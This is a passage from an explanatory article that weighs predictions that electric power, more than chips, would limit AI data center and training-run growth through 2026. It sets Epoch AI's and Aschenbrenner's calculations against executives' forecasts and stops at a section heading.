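# Predictions that electric power would limit AI growth, and how they fared through 2026

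## What it means for electric power to be the limit

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that draw electricity day and night. From 2024 onward, executives, analysts and researchers forecast that electricity supply would limit how much AI computing companies could bring online by the late 2020s more than chip supply would. In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI examined four possible obstacles to larger training runs through 2030 (power, chip manufacturing, data, and communication delays inside the computation) and concluded that power would probably be the first to limit them. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited".

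The forecast matters because much of AI's progress has come from using more computing power. The AI developer Anthropic wrote in a policy report that capabilities grow predictably with the compute and energy used in training. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay progress. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. They calculated that if compute grew only as fast as OpenAI was projecting, agents would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Their model ties progress in algorithms to spending on compute and excludes the possibility that AI improves its own software without more hardware, which biases it toward long delays. It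 also applies to any cause of slower compute growth, not just a power shortage.

### From power plant to chip

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from a power plant to a substation near the data center, where transformers lower the voltage. Inside the building, backup batteries and converters pass the power on to racks of servers, and a last set of converters beside each chip lowers the voltage to less than one volt. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes this route as a cascade in which voltage falls and current rises at every stage. A rack that drew one megawatt (MW, a million watts) at the usual 48 volts would need a current of about 20,000 amperes, so designers are moving to 800 volts.

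Shortages can occur at each stage of supplying power. Generation depends on turbines, fuel and years of construction. When transmission lines are congested, cheap plants on the far side cannot deliver all they could produce. Substations have a fixed capacity. To decide whether a new site fits, grid operators usually subtract the capacity they have already promised from what the lines and substations can carry without overheating, then compare the remainder with the site's largest possible draw in the peak hour of the year. They can therefore refuse a site because the grid would lack capacity for it during a few hours a year. Transformers are scarce enough that an OpenAI manager told The Information the company had almost considered assembling its own.

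Inside the building, high power density makes cooling difficult. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one rack of 72 Nvidia processors uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and only liquid cooling can remove that much heat from so small a space. The chips that finally use the electricity need their own factories, memory and packaging.

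### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and chips

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use equal to one billion watts, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity used over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh per year. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), written for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that American data centers of all kinds used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of about 22 GW.

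A site's size in gigawatts can refer to the power used by the computing equipment alone (IT power) or by the whole site, including cooling and conversion losses (facility power). The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE at peak demand of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so a data center with 1 GW of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW in total.

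Rated capacity also differs from average use. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because chips sit idle between jobs and equipment goes down for maintenance. Average use is a lower share of the grid connection, about 50% by Smith and colleagues' estimate, because operators request spare capacity as a precaution. The same laboratory's central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, which is an average draw of 74 GW but implies 148 GW of connections at 50% use. Reports of the same forecast could therefore give figures that differ by a factor of two.

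To get from gigawatts to chips, Epoch AI's 2024 analysis started with the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI processor, which is rated at 700 watts. Nvidia's specification for a large H100 cluster implied 1.96 times that much once processors, networking and other server parts joined the sum, and cooling and power distribution added another factor of 1.2:

700 W × 1.96 × 1.2 ≈ 1,650 W, which Epoch AI rounded up to 1,700 W per chip.

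Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 MW at 1,700 watts each. At the same rate, one gigawatt of facility power runs roughly 590,000 H100s.

That figure holds for one generation of hardware. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that Microsoft's planned Fairwater site in Wisconsin would have about 5 million H100-equivalents on completion, and the group expected it to need 3.3 GW. That is about 1.5 million per gigawatt, two and a half times the number of actual H100s the same power could run. The overhead has changed less. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplied chip power by 2.44 to get facility power, so the processors use about 40% of the site's power.

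### When a limit binds

A binding limit is the input whose shortage sets how much AI computing comes online, so that more of any other input would add nothing. The idea comes from economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, used the term "binding constraint" for whatever holds back a poor country's growth, and they asked what evidence would tell one candidate from another. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, wrote the version for AI as a formula:

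usable computing power = min(P_A, P_C)

Here P_A is the power that the grid or an on-site plant can deliver to AI equipment, and P_C is the power that all installed chips would draw at full load. Whichever is smaller decides the result. Take an invented country over three years, and count its chips by the facility power they would need:

| Year | Chips on hand | Energized capacity | Computing that runs | Binding limit |
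|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 GW | 12 GW | 10 GW | chips |
| 2 | 18 GW | 15 GW | 15 GW | power |
| 3 | 25 GW | 28 GW | 25 GW | chips |

Energized capacity means data center space that is complete and receiving electricity. In year 1 the country was short of chips, so another power plant would have added no computing. In year 2 chips needing 3 GW cannot run for lack of energized capacity. At 1,700 watts each, that is nearly 1.8 million H100s. Then a new transmission line opens, and by year 3 the country is short of chips again. The limit can be expected to switch like this because chip factories and grid projects both add capacity in large steps and on unrelated schedules. Two countries can also face different limits in the same year. Dunnmon and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the United States was increasingly short of deliverable power while China was short of advanced chips.

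Besides power and chips, memory, construction labor or money can also be the limit. Companies also plan ahead. A firm that expects to have 15 GW of power will try not to buy chips that need 18 GW, so power can hold back its growth for years without leaving any chips in storage. Chips sitting idle for lack of power are therefore strong evidence that power is the limit, but the absence of idle chips is only weak evidence that it isn't.

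### Four claims in one phrase

People who call electric power the limit on AI growth may mean any of four things, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

A country may generate too little electricity overall. Fortune (2026) reported that NERC, the body that monitors the reliability of the North American grid, expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW in ten years, after 25 years of little growth. Forecast growth in demand doesn't by itself show that supply will fall short. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argued that American supply had stayed flat because demand had, and cited electricity prices that had barely changed after inflation. The size of the country matters a great deal, since 30 GW of AI data centers would take about 5% of average American generation and about 90% of Britain's. The claim would be supported if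 energized capacity grew more slowly across many regions at once and developers couldn't make up the difference by building their own plants.

Electricity may exist but reach a data center late. Time to power is the wait between requesting electricity at a site and receiving it. This wait can limit growth because, according to Song and colleagues, a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work to supply it can take 5 to 10 years. Works in Progress attributes the American problem to connections rather than a lack of energy. Song and colleagues also report that some finished buildings have no connection, which would be the clearest evidence of this limit.

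The prices developers pay to get power sooner are also evidence of whether power is the limit. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Memphis data center in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, and the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines beside it. Other developers have bought small turbines derived from jet engines. In a handful of American examples, these cost over 50% more than larger, more efficient plants but can start running in 18 to 24 months instead of 36 to 48. Developers would not pay that premium if waiting did them no harm. But if paying it reliably gets them power earlier, the wait limits only those who cannot or will not pay.

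Even a country with plenty of power and short waits may have no single place able to supply a very large data center. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) notes that the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, while training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Smaller sites run into the same problem. Oracle's Larry Ellison spoke of as many as 20 buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, but people involved told The Information that the Texas grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready. This claim applies more to training than to everyday use, because a company can easily spread its users' requests over many sites. Training can also be spread over several sites linked by fiber-optic cable, though this adds complexity. If the claim is right, the largest sites should stop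 growing while total capacity continues to rise, and developers should start splitting training runs they would have preferred to keep in one place.

The last possibility is that power is available but too expensive to be worth buying. This is the easiest of the four to check with arithmetic. Epoch AI modeled an American data center with 1 GW of IT power, a PUE of 1.14, 71% average use and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

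1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 TWh a year, or about $590 million.

The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, mostly for servers, and electricity makes up about 7% of that. If the price of electricity tripled, the total would rise by about 14%. That would hurt, but it probably wouldn't stop a company that had already decided to buy the chips. Two things weaken this conclusion somewhat. The model assumes grid power, and on-site generation would probably cost more. Epoch AI also expected in 2024 that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips in a training run would cost around 40% as much as the chips. If developers turned down power they could have had and gave its price as the reason, that would be evidence that the price of power limits AI growth.

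### Delay and cap

A power shortage can delay projects, or it can stop capacity from growing past some level. In 2025, Epoch AI expected the milder outcome, with power problems adding months rather than years to construction times. In the data, a constant delay differs from a cap because it leaves the growth rate unchanged. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reported in September 2026 that the IT power of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If every new site had opened six months late, the largest data center on any given date would have had about a third less IT power, but that figure would still have doubled every ten months.

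Delays slow growth when they lengthen. If each doubling brought two more months of waiting than the one before, the record would double every 12 months instead of every ten, and over three years it would grow eightfold instead of twelvefold. Under a true cap, the record would level off and stay there, even as companies offered more money. Computing could still grow slowly, because operators could replace old chips with better ones. Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per watt rose about 28% a year from 2010 to 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing much faster, about fourfold a year.

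How a forecast scores depends on the year it covers and on whether one counts announced or energized capacity. A one-year delay is enough to make a prediction about 2026 come true and a prediction about 2030 fail. The technology writer Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, described a data center announcement as a claim on power, land and equipment that may not turn into consumption. A rise or fall in announcements is therefore weak evidence about the limit, and energized capacity is the better measure.

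A power shortage is only one possible cause of slower growth in AI capacity. Growth would also slow if memory ran short, lenders became less willing to lend, or customers wanted less AI. The case that power is the limit is strong only where growth slows and there are also chips without electricity or finished buildings without a power connection.

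## What executives and commentators predicted

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, predicted a shortage of electricity for AI at least six times between 2023 and early 2026, and gave a date each time. By August 2023, he expected the United States to go from a shortage of silicon to a shortage of electricity within two years, according to China Daily's *Elon Musk* (2023).

### Musk's sequence of shortages

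By 1 March 2024, when Times News (2024) covered his remarks to the Bosch Connected World conference, Musk had added a shortage of voltage transformers between the shortages of chips and electricity. New Atlas' *Elon Musk* quoted him as saying that chips had been scarce a year earlier and transformers would be scarce next. He predicted that in 2025, companies "just can't find enough electricity to run all the chips."

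Musk repeated the sequence on 8 April 2024 in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. According to the machine-written summary in Longport's *Musk* (2024), he estimated that power would become the main limit in one to two years. SowetanLIVE (2024) reported that he also said a lack of advanced chips was holding up the training of xAI's Grok 2 model.

In May 2025, Elon Musk told CNBC that people would start having trouble with power generation "maybe by the middle of next year, end of next year" (Newsio, 2025). He said the limit at that moment was "still chips, kind of chips today", according to the transcript quoted by Musk Wiki, an unofficial collection. In January 2026, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "maybe even later this year" manufacturers would make more chips than anyone could turn on (Fortune, 2026).

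Over two and a half years, Musk changed his predicted date for the shortage from mid-2025 to the end of 2026. His forecast could still prove right, but the change is a reason to trust its direction more than its timing.

Musk gave his reasons at length in an interview on 5 February 2026. Patel published the transcript as *Elon Musk*, and Ma (2026) covered the interview the next day. Musk argued that chip output was growing exponentially while electricity output outside China was nearly flat. John Collison, cofounder of the payments company Stripe and the second interviewer, asked why developers couldn't build private power plants beside their data centers. Musk answered that xAI had done so, but that manufacturers had sold out of gas turbines through 2030. The scarcest parts were the turbines' blades and vanes, which only three companies in the world cast. He considered solar power easier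 in principle, but said that import tariffs, land and permits slowed it.

Musk also argued that outsiders underestimate how much generation a data center needs. By his estimate, 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors require about 300 MW of power plants:

300 MW ÷ 110,000 ≈ 2.7 kW per processor

That figure includes networking and other servers, 40% extra for cooling on the hottest days, and another 20–25% so that some generators can be out of service. The cooling and spare generators together bring the total to about 1.7 times the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI's PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 doesn't include spare generators, which a developer that leaves the grid has to build itself.

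Patel objected that energy makes up only 10–15% of the cost of owning a data center, and that turbine makers can expand. Musk replied that the problem was getting electricity at all. His forecast was about supply, so a rise in electricity prices alone wouldn't confirm it. He expected power to be the limit one year ahead, but chips to be the limit after three to four years. That change depended on moving data centers into orbit, which he predicted would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. He expected that within five years the AI capacity launched each year would exceed everything installed on Earth. Patel calculated that launching 100 GW a year would take about 10,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, more than one an hour.

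In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the 36-month forecast with "No." He argued that flat electricity output is a policy choice that a country can change, and that America had built little partly because building more wasn't profitable. This is a good objection to a permanent limit but a weaker one to a deadline ten months away, because a policy change in February would be too late to produce a power plant by December.

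### Zuckerberg and the gigawatt data center

In an interview recorded on 18 April 2024 (Zuckerberg and Patel, *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3*, 2024), Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that the shortage of AI processors was easing and that companies would run into energy constraints before further spending stopped being worthwhile (transcript in Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*). Many data centers drew 50 to 100 MW at the time, and a big one might draw 150 MW. Nobody had built a 1 GW data center. He thought somebody would, but "it's not going to be next year."

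Zuckerberg's explanation was the time it takes to add power, since new power plants and transmission lines must go through heavily regulated permitting and can take many years. When Patel suggested that a trillion dollars might solve the problem, Zuckerberg answered, "I think it's time." He left open whether companies could avoid the problem by spreading a training run over several sites, and said the industry might overcome its bottlenecks quickly.

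DatacenterDynamics reported the interview as confirmation that energy was already the largest bottleneck. Zuckerberg did say that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, so he already saw some limit. But he didn't rank energy above every other obstacle, and he spoke mostly about sites several times larger than any that existed.

### Gartner's 40 percent

On 12 November 2024 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that a lack of power would leave 40% of existing AI data centers "operationally constrained" by 2027. It expected shortages to limit the growth of new data centers from 2026, and it called higher electricity prices inevitable. Gartner didn't define "operationally constrained" in its announcement, so the term could cover both a site that reduces its load for a few hours a year and one with half its chips switched off.

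The forecast also relied on an estimate of AI's electricity use that Gartner later cut. The first column below comes from ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators*, and the second from Gartner's 10 June 2026 forecast (Gartner, 2026). The 2024 figures may include cooling, so the last column adds a share of Gartner's figure for cooling and other infrastructure, proportional to the AI servers' electricity use.

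| Year | AI servers, 2024 forecast | AI servers, 2026 forecast | 2026 forecast with share of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 335 TWh | 95 TWh | 147 TWh |
| 2026 | 401 TWh | 175 TWh | 267 TWh |
| 2027 | 500 TWh | 258 TWh | 395 TWh |

In 2024 Gartner put AI servers' electricity use at 195 TWh for 2023, but the growth rates in its 2026 release imply only about 52 TWh for 2024, or about 82 TWh with cooling. The original forecast evidently started too high or counted something different, so the lower figures don't prove that power ran short.

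Gartner nevertheless strengthened its claim about power. In June 2026 its analyst Linglan Wang described AI capacity as "now constrained by power availability", and Gartner predicted that grid supply would be insufficient for future data center construction as annual use passed 1,200 TWh by 2030. Seven months earlier, Gartner (2025) had expected 980 TWh for that year. Gartner also expected electricity use by AI servers to grow 84% in 2026, the same rate as in 2025. Power constraints are compatible with that growth if developers generate their own power, or if they would have built even more with a better grid. The two claims are more consistent with power delaying AI growth than with power capping it.

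### Huang and the comparison with China

On 5 November 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Financial Times, without naming a date, that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) gave two of his reasons: American states were considering many new AI rules, and Beijing was subsidizing energy for companies that used Chinese chips. *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) notes that he soon softened the remark.

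A month later, on 3 December, Huang explained his view more fully at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. According to CSIS's transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he divided AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He said China had twice as much energy as the United States and was "growing straight up", while American supply was flat. He also said China built faster, and that an American data center took about three years to build. But he put the United States generations ahead in chips and about six months ahead in the best models.

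His other argument was price. He told the Financial Times that "power is free" in China, according to Gizmodo, and at CSIS he put American energy costs at four to eight times the subsidized Chinese level. In Epoch AI's model, free power would save operators of Nvidia's chips only about 7% of annual costs. Cheap electricity is worth more to operators of less efficient chips, and Gizmodo notes that the Chinese subsidies go only to data centers that use domestic chips.

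Other commentators had made the comparison that summer. Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, quoted Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, who found that people there considered energy for data centers a "solved problem". David Fishman, a specialist in Chinese electricity, told Roytburg that China has at least twice the generating capacity it needs, while the typical American margin is 15%. China can therefore absorb more new demand, but the difference doesn't establish when, or whether, American developers will run out of power.

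### The dispute over spare capacity

In mid-2024, while the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI were publishing more detailed calculations, participants in an online forum argued about whether a shortage of power plants could limit AI training. The case for a limit assumed that companies would install 5 million H100s a year in the United States from 2024 through 2026, and that each needed 2 kW including overhead:

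15 million × 2 kW = 30 GW

The United States generates about 500 GW on average. Since even a gas plant takes two or three years to build, developers would have had to start on all 30 GW at the beginning of 2024.

Doubters replied that 500 GW is only the average demand. American plants can generate more than 1,000 GW, because utilities build for the hours of highest demand. A data center that switched off in those hours could run on existing plants the rest of the time. The other side answered that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle, and that some of the spare plants are old, inefficient or legally restricted to a few hours a year.

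Based on the numbers in the debate, the doubters have the stronger case on cost. One participant supposed that an H100 loses about $8,000 of its value each year. At that rate, idling it for 10% of the year wastes $800, and for 1%, $80. Waiting two years for a new power plant costs far more. But the doubters' argument leaves open whether local lines can carry the extra power, and one participant pointed out that a future training run might need 6 GW at a single campus.

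In February 2026, Musk cited the same gap between peak capacity and average use to argue that robots and cars would not face the shortage, since they can charge at night in many places. He still expected a shortage for large data centers because they concentrate their demand.

### Which predictions have a test

The table shows which of the four claims about power each prediction makes. If a speaker didn't say how to test a prediction, the last column gives the result that would most directly contradict what the speaker said.

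| Speaker and date | Prediction | Kind of limit | Deadline | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, August 2023 | The US goes from a silicon shortage to an electricity shortage | Total supply | August 2025 | Chips are still scarcer than power in the US in mid-2025 |
| Musk, by 1 March 2024 | Companies can't find electricity for all their chips (no region given) | Total supply | End of 2025 | Companies power nearly all the chips they receive in 2025 |
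| Musk, 8 April 2024 | Power supply becomes AI's main limit (no region given) | Total supply | April 2026 | Another input still sets the pace in April 2026 |
| Zuckerberg, 18 April 2024 | Nobody has a 1 GW data center next year (no region given) | Single site | End of 2025 | One site reaches 1 GW of energized capacity in 2025 |
| Gartner, 12 November 2024 | Power constrains 40% of existing AI data centers (no region given) | Total supply and late delivery | 2027 | Fewer than 40% face such constraints, on an agreed definition |
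| Gartner, 12 November 2024 | Shortages limit new data centers (no region given) | Total supply and late delivery | From 2026 | Developers finish new sites in 2026 without waiting for power |
| Musk, May 2025 | People start to have trouble with power generation | Total supply | End of 2026 | Almost nothing could |
| Musk, January and February 2026 | Chips pile up that nobody can turn on (outside China) | Total supply | End of 2026 | No large stock of chips is waiting for power |
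| Musk, 5 February 2026 | Orbit is the cheapest place for AI | Total supply on Earth | February 2029 | Computing still costs less on the ground |
| Gartner, 10 June 2026 | Grid supply is insufficient for new data centers (worldwide) | Total supply | 2030 | Grids can supply the sites developers want to build |
| Huang, November and December 2025 | China's energy advantage helps it win the AI race | Total supply and price | None | No stated result |

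Musk's 2026 forecast of unused chips is the easiest of his forecasts to check. It is also the one that could most easily turn out wrong, because companies that expect a power shortage will order fewer chips. His May 2025 version is too easy to fulfil, since one developer in trouble would be enough.

Some widely repeated statements can't be scored. Huang said every future data center will be power-limited but gave no year. In CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, Maryam Cope calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress" but gives no measurement that could prove the claim wrong. She cites a 2024 investor presentation in which ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, warned that energy use could cap AI training if the industry doesn't address cost and power. That warning is consistent with either outcome.

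### What the speakers knew and what they were selling

Executives have information that outsiders lack. Musk had dealt with turbine suppliers and with utilities that, he said, took a year to study a connection. To get a gigawatt running for xAI, his staff combined many turbines and, after trouble with permits in Tennessee, built the power plant across the border in Mississippi. His account is good evidence of how hard it was for one company in a hurry to get power. Caroline Golin, Google's head of energy market development, also drew on her company's experience. She said in February 2025 that Google had found too little capacity on the system to power its data centers in the short term, Newsio reported. But Musk's forecast of a pile of unused chips depends on both the world's total chip output and all the power connections waiting for it, and no single buyer sees both.

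Many of the speakers also stood to gain. SpaceX and xAI had just agreed to merge when Musk gave the February interview, and SpaceX could sell computing in orbit if power on Earth ran short. The Information's *Inside Musk's Merger, Palantir's Impressive Revenue Growth, New Disney CEO* (2026) valued the merger at $250 billion and featured the analyst Craig Moffett, who called the industrial logic of space data centers "thin". Musk also told Patel that Tesla and SpaceX were each working toward making 100 GW of solar cells a year, and that xAI would probably lead the industry because it could turn on chips faster than its rivals. These interests are a reason to discount the orbital forecast heavily, but they explain less about his 2023 and 2024 statements, which came well before the merger.

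Huang wanted American policy to favor energy production, which would let customers install more of his chips. He also wanted permission to sell in China, and he had long called the export ban a failure, according to Tom's Hardware's *'China is going to win the AI race'*. A warning that China is ahead serves both aims. But a chip seller gains little by telling customers they may not be able to run the chips they buy, so his complaint about the American power supply deserves some weight.

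Gartner sells research and advice, and its 2024 announcement directed clients to a report on the same shortage. Zuckerberg was mainly a buyer of chips and power, so he had less to sell on this subject than the others. But he had a position to defend. He argued for releasing Meta's models openly in the same interview where he cited physical constraints, including energy, as a reason to doubt that AI would suddenly run out of control.

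## What calculated forecasts predicted

Executives rarely showed the arithmetic behind their predicted dates, but a few researchers showed theirs, so readers can trace an error in those forecasts to the input that caused it. The most detailed of these forecasts is Epoch AI's August 2024 analysis of whether AI developers could keep quadrupling the size of their largest training runs every year until 2030.

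The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP, or 2 followed by 25 zeros. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, the largest in 2030 would take about 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4.

### The power a 2030 run would need

Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP and needed about 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected it to need far less than 5,000 times the power. Chips were doing about 28% more computing per watt each year, which would make them four times as efficient by the end of the decade. Developers were also starting to switch training from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which are less precise but take about half the energy to process. Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, and at that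 pace they would last three times as long by 2030. Spreading the same computation over three times as long cuts the power needed at any moment to a third.

4 × 2 × 3 = 24

5,000 ÷ 24 × 27 MW ≈ 5.6 GW, which Epoch AI rounded up to 6 GW.

The assumption that training runs will become three times as long is the easiest to doubt. Meta trained Llama in 72 days, so such a run would take about seven months, and companies that compete to release new models every few months may not want to wait that long. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same calculation would give about 17 GW.

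### The power one developer could get

To estimate supply, Epoch AI first put the capacity of all American data centers at about 40 GW, since they were using a little over 20 GW on average, about half of what they could draw. Utilities in Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center hub, were planning for growth of 10–17% a year, and Goldman Sachs expected 15% nationally. At 15% a year, capacity would reach about 90 GW by 2030.

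Most of that would go to websites, cloud storage and other ordinary computing. These uses took about 37 GW in 2024, and with 8% growth a year they would need about 60 GW by 2030. That left 30 GW for AI, ten times what North American AI data centers had at the end of 2023. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would hold a third of this capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run:

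(90 − 60) GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

This is more than the 6 GW the run would need, so Epoch AI expected, on its central estimates, that there would be enough power for the trend to continue through 2030. But it concluded that power would probably be the first limit on still larger runs.

The 8 GW figure comes from subtracting one large number from another, so a small change in either number changes it a lot. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 11 GW and the largest developer about 3 GW, half of what it needed. At 20% growth, that developer would have about 15 GW. Epoch AI's own range for a single developer was 2 to 45 GW.

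The estimate also assumes that a company can train one model in many data centers at once, so Epoch AI checked whether communication between them would prevent this. A signal would take about 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber linking the main American sites, which is fast enough, and Epoch AI expected the links to carry enough data for runs of 3e29 FLOP or more. A company that preferred a single campus could expect 1 to 5 GW. The head of NextEra, a large American utility company, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but one for 5 GW would be hard to find. A campus with 5 GW could still complete a run of 2e29 FLOP, given more than 300 days.

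### Power compared with chips

Epoch AI converted each obstacle into the largest training run it would allow in 2030:

| Obstacle | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power on one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across linked American sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP (median 9e29) |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Communication delays inside the computation | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

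Epoch AI based its chip estimate on manufacturers' growth plans. In 2024 the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one AI chip, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory inside it. Epoch AI expected output of AI chips to grow by 30–100% a year. Its median estimate was that one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

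If 6 GW supports a run of 2e29 FLOP, 8 GW supports about 2.7e29. That is less than a third of the 9e29 that the median chip supply would allow, which is why Epoch AI named power as the most likely first limit. But the ranges for power and chips overlap between 1e29 and 2e30, so the ranking holds only for the central estimates. If each range is an 80% or 90% interval, with independent errors that are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, power has roughly a three-in-four chance of being the tighter limit and chips have roughly a one-in-four chance.

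Epoch AI also estimated the supply of chips worldwide but the supply of power only in the United States. A company willing to build in other countries would have more power than Epoch AI counted, but no more chips.

### Letting the power supply grow faster

Epoch AI assumed that the power supply for data centers would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were then forecasting. It called this assumption conservative and said it was unclear how far supply could grow if companies pushed hard to expand it. Its ranking of the limits on AI growth depends on this assumption.

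A run of 9e29 FLOP, the largest that the median chip supply would allow, would need about 27 GW by Epoch AI's method. If one developer can still use only 26% of the AI capacity in the country, the United States would need about 104 GW for AI instead of 30 GW:

27 GW ÷ 0.26 ≈ 104 GW

Between 2000 and 2010, the country added a net 250 GW of gas plants, or 25 GW a year. Three years of construction at that rate, with all the new capacity reserved for AI, would close the 74 GW gap. According to the central estimates, chips would then limit AI growth more than power would.

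Developers could afford the power, but getting it took years. Epoch AI put the cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt, compared with about $17,000 for the H100s that use a kilowatt. New transmission lines usually took about ten years. Power plants waited an average of five years in the interconnection queue, the list of projects seeking approval to connect to the grid, and transformers could take two years to arrive.

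Chip supply could also exceed what was planned in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, used all its most advanced production lines for AI, there would be enough chips for training runs of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. Power would then be the tighter limit again unless it had expanded too. The forecast therefore depended on which industry would exceed its 2024 plans by more. By December 2025, Epoch AI was arguing that power was a weaker limit than most people believed.

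Another assumption was that several companies would divide the country's AI capacity. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considered a national project that pooled it, and found that the project could complete a 3e29 run by the end of 2027 for a smaller share of American GDP per year than NASA received during the Apollo program. Pooling the computing resources would by itself bring progress forward by about a year. The 2030 limit applied to a single company, and part of it came from competition between companies.

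### Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster

Two months before Epoch AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a much higher figure for the same year, in Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. He estimated that the cluster of chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 was equal to about 10,000 H100s and drew about 10 MW. He then extended the growth of training compute, which he put at a factor of ten every two years:

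| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | $500 million |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Billions |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | Over $1 trillion |

He described these as rough calculations. The last cluster would take more than 20% of American electricity production.

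A cluster with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's could do 10,000 times as much computing in the same number of days, or 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI expected a training run of that size to need 6 GW. Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI therefore agreed about the size of the largest training run in 2030, but their estimates of the power it would need differed by a factor of about 17.

Epoch AI estimated that that run would need about 20 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of Aschenbrenner's number, mainly because it expected longer runs and less precise arithmetic. It also expected newer chips to need about 0.3 kW for each H100-equivalent, whereas Aschenbrenner assumed 1 kW for every year in his table. He thought the easy gains in chip efficiency would soon run out, and that companies would use any unexpected breakthrough to do more computing with the same power.

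Past growth in power demand is closer to Epoch AI's forecast than to Aschenbrenner's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needed by the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, and that the largest needed about 300 MW in March 2025. Aschenbrenner's power figures more than triple every year. He was right that the largest clusters would pass 100 MW in 2024, but an error in the growth rate affects a six-year forecast much more than a two-year one.

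Aschenbrenner called power "the binding constraint" and probably the largest obstacle on the supply side. Spare capacity was scarce, and owners had usually sold their power under long contracts. Yet he did not expect power to stop AI's growth. He calculated that about 1,200 new gas wells could supply a 100 GW cluster and that 40 drilling rigs could complete them in less than a year. The power plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build. He thought the real barriers were climate commitments and slow permitting, which the country could change.

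He considered chips a smaller problem than power because AI used less than 10% of TSMC's advanced production. This is less obvious from his own estimates for the whole industry, in which AI would need about as many advanced wafers by 2028 as TSMC made in 2024, and power equal to about 20% of American electricity production. His ranking therefore relies on the judgment that chip factories can expand more easily than the power supply. He acknowledged that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be the main limits on chip output in the near term.

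### The 2025 forecast for the largest run

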